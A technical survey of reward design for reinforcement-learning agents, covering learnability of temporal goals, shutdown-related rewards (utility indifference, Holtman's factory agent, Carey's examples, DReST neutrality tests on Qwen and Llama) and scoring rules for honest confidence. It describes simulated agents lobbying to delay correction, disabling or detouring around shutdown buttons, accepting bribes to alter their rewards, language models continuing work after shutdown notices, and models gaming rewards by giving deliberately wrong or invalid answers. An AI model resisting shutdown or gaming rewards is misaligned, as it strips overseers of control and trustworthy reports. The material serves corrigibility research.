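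When the task is to reach a goal, the designer can instead assume that successful runs under some optimal policy take at most L steps on average. At most a fraction ε of those runs can then take longer than L/ε steps. The agent can therefore maximise its chance of arriving within L/ε steps, which is a finitary task, and this reduces its overall chance of success by at most ε compared with the optimum. With L = 50 and ε = 0.01, the deadline is 5,000 steps. In the pair of environments from the proof, the average is 1/p steps, so any fixed L excludes the small values of p that cause the difficulty. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies the same kind of assumption to games in which players take turns.

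### Changing the task

A designer who cannot be sure what the environment is like can choose a less demanding objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective that assigns each run a score is PAC-learnable if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. This condition involves only the objective, so H is the same in every environment.

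Discounted reward passes the test because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, whatever happens after step H changes the return by at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this bound is below 0.1 from step 44 onwards. "Always good" fails because a run that has been good for H steps can still score either 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues use the test to show that both discounted reward machines and Littman and colleagues' logic, in which operators expire at random, are learnable. When "always" can expire, an action that fails once in a million steps scores almost as well as one that never fails, so the agent no longer needs to tell them apart.

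But the guarantee now covers only the modified task, and discounting and expiry allow extra risks. Moving the discount or the chance of continuing closer to 1 reduces those risks, but the agent then needs more samples.

Another option is to keep the task but not choose ε in advance. Yang and colleagues cite Ashok and colleagues' algorithm for this as well. It runs for a set time, then returns a policy and the ε it can guarantee for that policy. That ε may be 1, which makes the guarantee trivial.

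### Learning in the limit

If the designer insists on the original task in every finite environment, the only guarantee left is that the agent will eventually learn it. Alur and colleagues had listed as an open problem whether any algorithm could guarantee even this for all formulas, and Le and colleagues solved it with their series of discounted problems. Their algorithm limits the probability of failure on the k-th problem to 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many attempts fail.

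Shao also proves convergence to an optimal policy, using Q-learning with a reward for each accepting move of the automaton. The agent learns faster because each real step also updates its estimates for every other state the automaton could have been in. The proof requires a low enough reward and a high enough discount factor, and Shao gives a way to set both from the number of states and p_min. Shao bounds one of the quantities involved, the expected number of accepting moves before the agent gets stuck where it can make no more, by |S|/p_min.

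That bound is too low in general. Suppose a robot should keep returning to a dock, but its policy sends it down a ten-step corridor that ends in a trap. Each step succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns the robot to the dock. With 11 states, the bound is 22, but the robot is at the dock 1,024 times on average before it reaches the trap. The convergence theorem still holds, since it establishes only that suitable values exist. But a designer who relies on the formula could set the reward far too high.

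Palasamudram and colleagues (2026) avoid having to know p_min by guessing it. In stage k, their algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as its guess for p_min, its tolerance and its allowed chance of failure. If p_min is 0.01, the guess is low enough from stage 7 on. Once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy within the tolerance is exactly optimal. As in Le and colleagues' proof, only finitely many stages fail, so from some stage on the algorithm produces only optimal policies.

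Under the worst-case formula for that gap, this stage could come very late. With 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the gap could be as small as 10⁻⁵⁸, which the tolerance reaches only at stage 193. On nine standard benchmarks, however, the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. One of these benchmarks tests nothing, because its best achievable probability of reaching the goal is given as 0, so every policy is optimal. In another, where the goal is reachable with certainty, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the agent's upper and lower bounds on its chance of success began to converge only around stage 16. Anyone relying on those bounds would have had to keep training the agent long after it had found the best policy.

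## Rewards meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown

The rules described so far reward an agent for doing a task. Whatever the task and environment, the people in charge will usually want to be able to switch the agent off, but an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to stop them. Gunter and colleagues study whether an agent that accepts shutdown still does so when the environment changes slightly. Researchers have proposed general reward rules for the separate problem of getting an agent to accept shutdown in the first place.

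A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set, because the agent resists shutdown if the reward is too small and tries to get switched off if it is too large. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives the example of an agent that never does any useful work because its large reward for shutdown leads it to shut down even when nothing is wrong with it.

### Paying exactly what shutdown costs

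Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives an agent that is shut down the same reward it would otherwise have expected. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) applies the idea to an agent that runs a car factory. In each step the agent can build ten cars, petrol or electric. Each petrol car adds 2 to its reward and each electric car adds 1. When people no longer want petrol cars, they press a button, and from then on each petrol car subtracts 2. The agent can also lobby to hasten or delay the press, but it builds one fewer car in each step it lobbies. The button stands for any correction, including a full shutdown.

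If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button after step 6. In one simulation, each step of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, and the agent put it off for all 25 steps of the run. Tuning the rewards can remove this incentive. At one level of lobbying power, the agent stops lobbying if the reward for an electric car after the press is exactly 2. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. But the designer would have to find that value before starting the agent.

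Holtman's rule has the agent compute the balance itself. Let V_N(x) be the expected return from state x for an agent that goes on maximising the normal reward, and V_S(x) the expected return for an agent that maximises the reward that applies after the press. At the moment of the press, the agent receives an extra

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

Suppose the factory runs forever and γ is 0.9. Ten petrol cars per step are worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and ten electric cars per step are worth 100. The extra payment is 100, so the agent expects 200 whether or not people press the button. If it lobbied, it would lose a petrol car and gain nothing. In the simulations, the agent with this payment never lobbied, even when one step of lobbying could have delayed the button press by five steps.

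### What Holtman proves, and for which worlds

Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like one with only the normal reward before the button is pressed, and exactly like one with only the other reward from the press onwards. The compensating reward given at the press doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so it can't affect that choice. It brings the agent's total expected return at that moment to V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N. Before the press, the agent therefore assigns every future state the same value as an agent with no button would, so the two choose the same actions.

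The proof covers all transition probabilities that meet two conditions, and it sets one condition on the rewards:

- Under each of the rewards involved, the agent's best action leaves its own reward function intact.
- The world reacts in the same way whichever of these reward functions the agent has. A person who reads the agent's program and treats it accordingly would break this condition.
- The rewards themselves don't depend on which reward function the agent has.

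A more complex version of the extra reward term works without the condition on how the world reacts, but every version needs some restriction on the world. Holtman shows this with two imaginary animals. The Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, whatever the agent does. The Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the extra term from its reward function. In the simulation, the agent refused four cars but accepted six. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for altering its own reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. However, a penalty that large could lead an agent to put a lot of resources into protection against meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatens to alter its reward function.

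Within these limits, Holtman's rule covers a very large class of environments with one formula. But the payment depends on the transition probabilities, so the agent has to predict correctly what it would earn under two different rewards. If a separate program computed the payment and set it to 110 in the factory example, the agent would be 10 better off with the button pressed. If people were otherwise never going to press the button, the agent would give up four petrol cars to make them press it.

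### An agent that ignores its button

An agent that acts as if it had no button also has no reason to protect the button. In another simulation, electric car production would be disabled at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. It didn't, because it expected to go on making petrol cars. At step 6, just before people pressed the button, it also invested in a better petrol production line that it would never use. After the press, it made electric cars for a few steps and then made nothing.

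Holtman fixes the first of these faults with a penalty of 10,000 per step whenever an agent with the post-press reward could no longer earn at least 5. The agent then paid for the protection. The original payment had also left the agent indifferent to building a second petrol line under a sub-agent that ignores stop signals, and the penalty stopped it from doing so. The penalty would not stop the agent from building an unstoppable line for petrol engines, because the reward after the press counts only complete cars. The designer must also choose the penalty and the minimum of 5 to suit the environment.

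Carey describes how an agent might avoid its shutdown button. The agent has to obey a shutdown order if it is in a state where it can receive one, and it earns as much reward by shutting down there as by carrying on. It can also detour around that state. If the detour brings a slight net loss of reward, the agent stays on the main path and obeys. If the detour brings a slight net gain, perhaps because the agent can use the button's hardware for something else, the agent takes it and never receives the order. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the agent's reward contains a sign error. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, enough to make the agent harmful on average.

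Holtman's proof doesn't rule out an agent disabling its shutdown button when doing so increases its normal reward, since an agent with only the normal reward would do the same. In Holtman's simulation, the agent would disable the button when this raised production by 1%, but not when it lowered production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making interference difficult. For example, a remote centre could keep sending signed permission messages, and the agent would treat their absence as a button press. To get round this, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

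Carey also considers a compensating reward that adjusts continually so that the agent never gains by avoiding the shutdown button. The agent is then exactly indifferent, and its reward no longer determines what it does. It could let a human decide whenever its options tie, but they would tie whenever it could affect its own shutdown, so it would lose most of its autonomy.

### Rewarding variety in the length of a run

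Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, try to train agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. Such an agent may prefer one run to another of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. They call this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". By their definition, an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

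Training an agent to choose at random requires an unusual reward, because no Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. Theirs is called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same environment many times. Each time is a mini-episode, and the series is a meta-episode. Nothing the agent observes tells it which mini-episode it is in or what it did in earlier ones. Suppose the agent is in mini-episode i, and its run has a length that it has already chosen a times in the series. Collecting a coin of value c then earns

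λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of lengths the agent can choose from, and m is the highest total value of coins it could collect in a run of the chosen length. Dividing by m makes a perfect run of any length worth 1 before the λ factor is applied. That factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

With two mini-episodes, two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, a perfect first mini-episode earns 1. A perfect second one earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949, if it is the same length as the first, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.054, if it is the other length. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.949 in total. An agent that chooses by fair coin toss repeats its first length half the time and earns 2.001 on average. Alternating would earn 2.054, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't know which mini-episode it is in.

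Two measures describe how well an agent meets the condition. Write P(l) for the probability that its run has length l. Neutrality is the entropy of these probabilities:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, it is 1 for an even mix, about 0.47 for a 90–10 mix and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

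usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l)/(most coins possible in runs of length l).

Suppose an agent chooses short runs half the time and long runs half the time. If it collects 2 out of 2 in short runs and 2 out of 3 in long ones, its usefulness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

### The theorem and a gap in its proof

According to Thornley and colleagues' main theorem, every policy that is optimal under DReST has the highest possible usefulness and neutrality, whenever the meta-episode has more than one mini-episode. Usefulness follows because the factor with λ is always positive, so collecting more coins in a run of a given length always earns more reward. For neutrality, they start with an agent that chooses one length more often than another. They even out the two probabilities in each mini-episode, working backwards from the last, and argue that each change raises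 the expected total reward.

This argument fails for long meta-episodes. If the agent chooses a length with probability p, each earlier mini-episode multiplies that length's factor by λ with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average reward for a perfect run of this length in mini-episode i is therefore

λ^(−(i − 1)/k) × (1 − (1 − λ)p)^(i − 1).

Weighting this by p for each length and adding up over all mini-episodes gives the expected total. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the totals are:

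| Policy | 2 mini-episodes | 64 mini-episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same length | 1.949 | 18.8 |
| One length a third of the time | 1.996 | 67.6 |
| Each length half the time | 2.001 | 66.9 |

With 64 mini-episodes, the number in the main experiment, an uneven mix of lengths earns more reward than an even one. The proof wrongly assumes that making the choice of length more even in one mini-episode never lowers the rewards in later ones. This can lower them, because a length that the agent rarely chooses comes to earn a very large reward. A perfect run of a length that the agent has avoided 63 times earns 27.6.

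At λ = 0.9 the error matters little, since a mix of one third and two thirds still has a neutrality of 0.92. It matters a great deal at λ = 0.5, where an even mix over 64 mini-episodes earns a reward of about 700, while choosing one length only 3% of the time earns about 125 million.

Agents trained with DReST nevertheless come close to an even mix, possibly because the learning algorithm credits each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode. The length that the agent has chosen less often then earns more reward on average, so the agent chooses it more often until both lengths earn the same average reward. This happens at an even mix, even where that mix isn't optimal over the whole series.

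### What the rule needs from each environment

DReST is a general rule, but k and m depend on the environment. The designer can often find k by counting the available lengths, and an error in k does limited harm because it changes the rewards for all lengths in a mini-episode by the same factor. To find m, the designer has to work out the best possible run of each length, which amounts to solving the environment once per length.

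Leaving out m can defeat the purpose of the reward, because always choosing the long run may then earn more than an even mix of long and short runs. If a perfect long run is worth 1 and a perfect short run 0.5, always choosing the long run earns 1.949 over two mini-episodes, while an even mix earns 1.501. In a longer series of 64 mini-episodes, the even mix earns more, at 50.2 compared with 18.8.

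Thornley and colleagues tested this by leaving out m in a gridworld with one coin for each length. One coin was worth 1, and they varied the value of the other from 0.01 to 100. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough, although a neutrality of 0.5 can mean choosing one length nearly 90% of the time.

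Thornley and colleagues suggest lowering λ if the estimate of m is worse than that. But a low λ combined with many mini-episodes makes some rewards enormous. At λ = 0.5, the agent gets a reward of about 3 billion for choosing a length it has avoided 63 times. When they tried 40 combinations of λ and series length, they capped rewards at 5. Even with the cap, low λ with long series made training unstable and reduced usefulness, while high λ with short series left agents preferring one length. They tuned both settings by trial and error and chose λ = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes.

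### From single gridworlds to unseen ones

In Thornley and colleagues' main experiment, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown by another four. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and had an average neutrality of 0.20, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time and averaged 0.99. Usefulness was similar (0.94 for the ordinary agents and 0.90 for DReST), and both groups learned at about the same speed.

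The results were similar in eight other gridworlds. In one of them, neither kind of agent found the most valuable coin, which was far from the start, but the DReST agents still chose each of the two lengths some of the time. Each agent used a table of states and was trained and tested in the same gridworld, so these experiments don't show whether the behaviour carries over to new environments.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds, used 96 more to choose settings, and evaluated the agents on 200 they had never seen.

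| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents in the training gridworlds but less useful in the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that having to vary their behaviour kept the DReST agents from overfitting. A neutrality of about 0.75 is well short of an even mix of the two lengths. An agent with that neutrality in every gridworld would choose one length nearly 80% of the time.

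In a later version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long run. On 500 test prompts with new kinds of task, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose a bad option.

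### Paying to influence shutdown

Choosing at random between a short run and a long one is not yet the behaviour the designer wants. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues argue that a capable agent with no preference about length would not do this, because real choices about shutdown are choices between gambles. For example:

| | Short run | Long run |
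|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 99% chance, 5 coins | 1% chance, 10 coins |
| Resist shutdown | 1% chance, 4 coins | 99% chance, 9 coins |

Resisting takes time and energy, so the agent collects one fewer coin whether the run is short or long. An agent that maximises expected coins still resists, because resisting earns 8.95 coins on average and allowing shutdown earns 5.05. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown earns more coins in short runs (5 instead of 4) and in long runs (10 instead of 9), so the neutral agent always allows it.

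Thornley and colleagues need several further premises to get from random choice in training to this pattern. The first is that a capable agent never considers any length impossible, whatever it does. If it ruled a length out, no evidence could change its mind. Under this premise, every choice it faces is between gambles that cover the same lengths, as in the table.

They also assume that having no preference between runs of different lengths carries over to gambles. If the agent prefers one gamble to another, it must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. This rules out preferences between gambles that have no lengths in common. For gambles that share only some of their lengths, they construct a set of six in which the agent would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on, until it would prefer the sixth to the first. They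 argue that a capable agent's preferences don't run in a circle, so it has none between gambles of this kind.

The next premise is that an agent doesn't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. Imagine an ice cream shop that chooses your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you like all the flavours equally, you won't pay the staff a dollar to rig the wheel. The dollar would be wasted, and Thornley and colleagues expect training to remove such waste.

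Finally, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent must have a way of allowing it that is better at some length and no worse at any other. If the agent also never picks an option when it prefers another available one, it never resists shutdown.

Cullen and colleagues' later version tests whether language models make this step, using 500 new prompts that involve chance, which the training prompts did not. In each, the model can accept a lower score at every run length to make a longer run more likely, which raises its expected score. Training reduced Qwen's average probability of choosing this option from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, it was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts for both models. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on 0.6% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

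This is a large change in the predicted direction, but under the theory the probability should be zero. If the models sampled their answers from these probabilities, Qwen would still accept a lower score to influence shutdown in about three cases out of ten, and Llama in about two. Further tests suggested that Qwen had learned roughly the intended rule, since it favoured influencing shutdown when this raised its score at each length and was close to indifferent when this did not change its score. Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at each length. In an earlier test on 100 prompts, the share on which a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer fell from 91% to 47%.

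The premise that resistance is costly has the same weakness as utility indifference. Suppose that dismantling the off switch gives the agent useful parts, so that resisting earns 5.1 coins in short runs and 10.1 in long ones. A neutral agent then resists every time, just as Carey's agent takes the profitable detour. If resisting earns 4 coins in short runs and 11 in long ones, neither option is better at every length, and the premises don't determine the choice. Cullen and colleagues describe a stronger condition, under which the agent maximises its expected score as if it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. In the second example, such an agent would allow shutdown if it thought short runs were 99% likely, and resist if it thought long runs were 99% likely. Thornley and colleagues argue that cases where resisting earns more are rare, because an agent nearly always has a better use for the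 resources that resisting would take.

### Is the cost worth paying?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that agents need this kind of training. Thornley proved earlier that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when it keeps running will try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad objects that nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it finds in the street and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing to run could be disastrous.

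Carey's paper contains a reply to this argument, which is that the request counts as evidence only if the agent has a roughly correct idea of what people want. In one of Carey's examples, a sign error makes the harmful action look best to the agent whatever it believes about the human's wishes, so it ignores the request. Cullen and colleagues intend DReST as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goal, and such agents can't be relied on to respect requests. Thorstad replies to arguments of this kind that being imperfectly aligned is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

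The experiments Thorstad reviews had mixed results. In one, three of thirteen language models kept working through a list of problems in 88% to 95% of cases after learning that a shutdown was coming. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. In a follow-up by other researchers, resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to comply. None of these tests involved serious harm, so they don't settle how an agent with more at stake would behave.

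Training for neutrality might fail for the same reasons as training for the right goal. Thornley and colleagues expect neutrality to be easier to train than the right goal, because the designer can observe the length of a run directly and the rule is simple. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other conditions carry over to new situations.

Thorstad also objects that neutral agents perform poorly. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail, and overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent collects as many coins as it can in a run of each length, but overlooks that it could make the run longer. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run 100, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary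 agent collects 100. Thorstad points out that this loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

The agent can lose any number of coins, but only a limited share of the total. With k lengths, an agent that is fully useful and chooses each length equally often always collects at least 1/k of the maximum possible, which is half in this example. The usefulness measure leaves out this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. When Thornley and colleagues describe the disadvantage of their method as small, they mean that DReST agents learn about as quickly as ordinary ones, which doesn't answer Thorstad's objection.

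One partial answer is that a deployed agent chooses between gambles, so it wouldn't toss a coin between a short run and a long one. But it still wouldn't give up any reward to make a long run more likely. Suppose a flat battery ends a run just as a shutdown does. If the robot goes to the charger, it collects a few fewer coins however long the run lasts, and the only benefit is a better chance of a long run. A robot that is neutral about run length therefore doesn't recharge. The designer could count only shutdowns ordered by people when measuring length, or add a reward for recharging and tune its size.

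## Rewards that make stated confidence honest on any question

Utility indifference and DReST both depend on quantities that the designer or the agent has to work out for each environment. Another reward rule needs no such quantities, but it covers the narrower task of answering a question and honestly stating how likely the answer is to be right.

Each question is a small environment. The agent, here a language model, gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. A checker then marks the answer right or wrong, and the run ends. The probability p that an answer is right varies between questions and answers, and the designer doesn't know it. The reward can depend only on the mark and the stated confidence.

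Developers usually train models on such questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not penalise wild guesses, and the model's stated confidence does not affect it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that judging models by accuracy alone also rewards unwarranted guessing.

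### Scoring a stated probability

A scoring rule gives a score to a stated probability after the outcome. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if anything else gives a worse one. The Brier rule is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

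p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty on any question. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 0.7, 0.25 for saying 0.9 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

The Brier penalty alone is still a bad reward, because the model also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on this penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to zero. Their remedy is to add a reward of 1 for a right answer. The expected total is then

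p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

When the model honestly states the probability p that its answer is right, its average reward is p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average, one that is 30% likely earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The reward formula doesn't contain p, so the same rule works for every question.

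However, the rule gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. The ordinary reward for correctness adds 0.1 in both cases.

### When a wrong answer earns more

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Combined with a reward of 1 for a right answer, it gives 1 + ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. An honest model expects

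p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.2 this is 0.2 − 0.32 − 0.18, or −0.30. The model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. An honest attempt earns more than that only if p is above about 0.65.

Whether a scoring rule has this problem depends on how an honest model's expected reward changes as p rises. The rate of change equals the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both at confidence p. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule encourages accuracy if this difference is never negative. With the logarithmic score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as q approaches 0, so the difference becomes negative.

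A larger reward λ for a right answer shrinks the problem but doesn't remove it. Improving an answer still lowers the expected reward when p is below 1/(1 + e^λ), which is 27% for λ = 1 and about 0.5% for λ = 5.3. As with the penalties for obstacles, one value of λ works for a whole class only if the designer knows a bound, in this case a lower bound on p.

The reward for a right answer also has to be large enough, even when the penalty is bounded. If the designer doubles the Brier penalty but keeps the reward at 1, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half.

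*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes all the smooth rules that encourage both accuracy and honesty. It starts from a quiz by Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Answering is worthwhile only if p, the probability of being right, is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

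Suppose an examiner sets a quiz with a random threshold t and counts the answer only if the stated confidence is above t. Overstating confidence then means the answer is counted in some quizzes where it loses points on average, while understating confidence means it is left out of some where it would gain points on average. Tan and colleagues prove that every suitable rule is a weighted mixture of such quizzes, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, where the amount for right answers is at least as large as the amount for wrong ones. The Brier rule with a reward of 1 corresponds to drawing t with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common than high ones.

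### Training language models on the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Answering these questions requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two necessary paragraphs, and another third lacked both. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer.

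They compared it with the untrained model and with a model trained only for correctness. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. They tested on HotpotQA questions, supplied with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

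| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The combined reward made stated confidence more honest with almost no loss of accuracy. After training on 15,000 maths problems, the model trained with the combined reward had 72.7% accuracy on maths and a calibration error of 10 points, compared with 72.9% and 26 points with the correctness reward. On other subjects, the combined reward led to 50.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 25 points, compared with 52.5% and 49 points.

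A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model had stated a confidence of 0.621, its accuracy, for every HotpotQA question, its calibration error would have been zero and its average Brier penalty 0.235. The actual penalty was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained only for correctness. Most of that improvement could have come from lowering confidence on all questions alike.

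The reward mattered much more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 points. Asking the model trained for correctness to write an analysis reduced its error only from 37 to 34 points.

### Giving up on hard questions

Damani and colleagues also tested the logarithmic score on a guessing game with five options. The model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, it soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, while with the Brier rule it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't resort to invalid answers, and its accuracy was 59.5%.

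Tan and colleagues found clearer evidence of giving up with a smaller model, on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two paragraphs at random. These are the accuracies by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, reward of 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty, reward of 1 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
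| Logarithmic, reward of 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems, DeepMath-103K, but did no visible harm on another, BigMath, so a designer who tuned the penalty only on BigMath would not have seen the problem.

A rule that meets the conditions can also do badly in training. One of Tan and colleagues' provably suitable rules led to 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for the correctness reward. When p is low, this rule gives only about half the expected reward of the Brier version, which may have weakened the incentive to learn hard problems.

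### Confidence that hardly varies

A model can only learn from the confidence values it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers before training. In their analysis, the training signal for a confidence value is the model's probability of stating it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 probability of being correct, but the model nearly always states 0.95 and states 0.3 only once in a thousand times. Stating 0.3 gets about 0.42 more reward, but the training signal for it is only about 0.0004.

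When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, its calibration error fell, but it didn't get better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. They then added a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning. The model answered each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer was the average of the question's success rate and the answer's mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers were right, the targets were 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. They balanced the training data so every target appeared equally often.

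With the reward unchanged, the calibration error after reinforcement learning fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on maths and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on other subjects. Accuracy rose by almost two points on both. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports similar clustering on programming tasks and proposes to stop training confidence as written text.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the training signals for accuracy and calibration conflict, and they train the two separately. This doesn't contradict the proof, because two goals can conflict during training even when the same policy is best for both. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, without the extra fine-tuning, separate training had a lower calibration error than the combined reward on maths (12.2 against 14.5 points) but a slightly higher one outside maths (32.4 against 31.2).

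### Rewarding a safe way out

The designer can reward the model for declining to answer, instead of asking it to state a confidence. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", and 0 for an error. Trying then has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if the probability of success is above c.

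This reward has the right optimal policy, but standard algorithms often fail to find it. In a maze with an easy-to-reach safe square, one algorithm stopped using the square when c was 0.1 and went there every time at all tested values of 0.3 or more. Once the agent almost always falls back, it hardly ever tries anything else, so the training signal nearly vanishes.

Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity for each task:

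(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error).

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the agent keeps trying. On AIME mathematics competition problems, a model trained this way made errors 8.9% of the time when told to be careful, compared with 79.1% when told to always answer. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It also did better than a model that was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and answered only when its confidence was above a chosen level.

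But the new objective has a different optimal policy. Suppose c is 0.8 and an attempt would succeed 10% of the time. Under the original reward, the agent should always fall back. Under the new objective, it should try with probability (1 − c)/(1 − 0.1), or about 22%.

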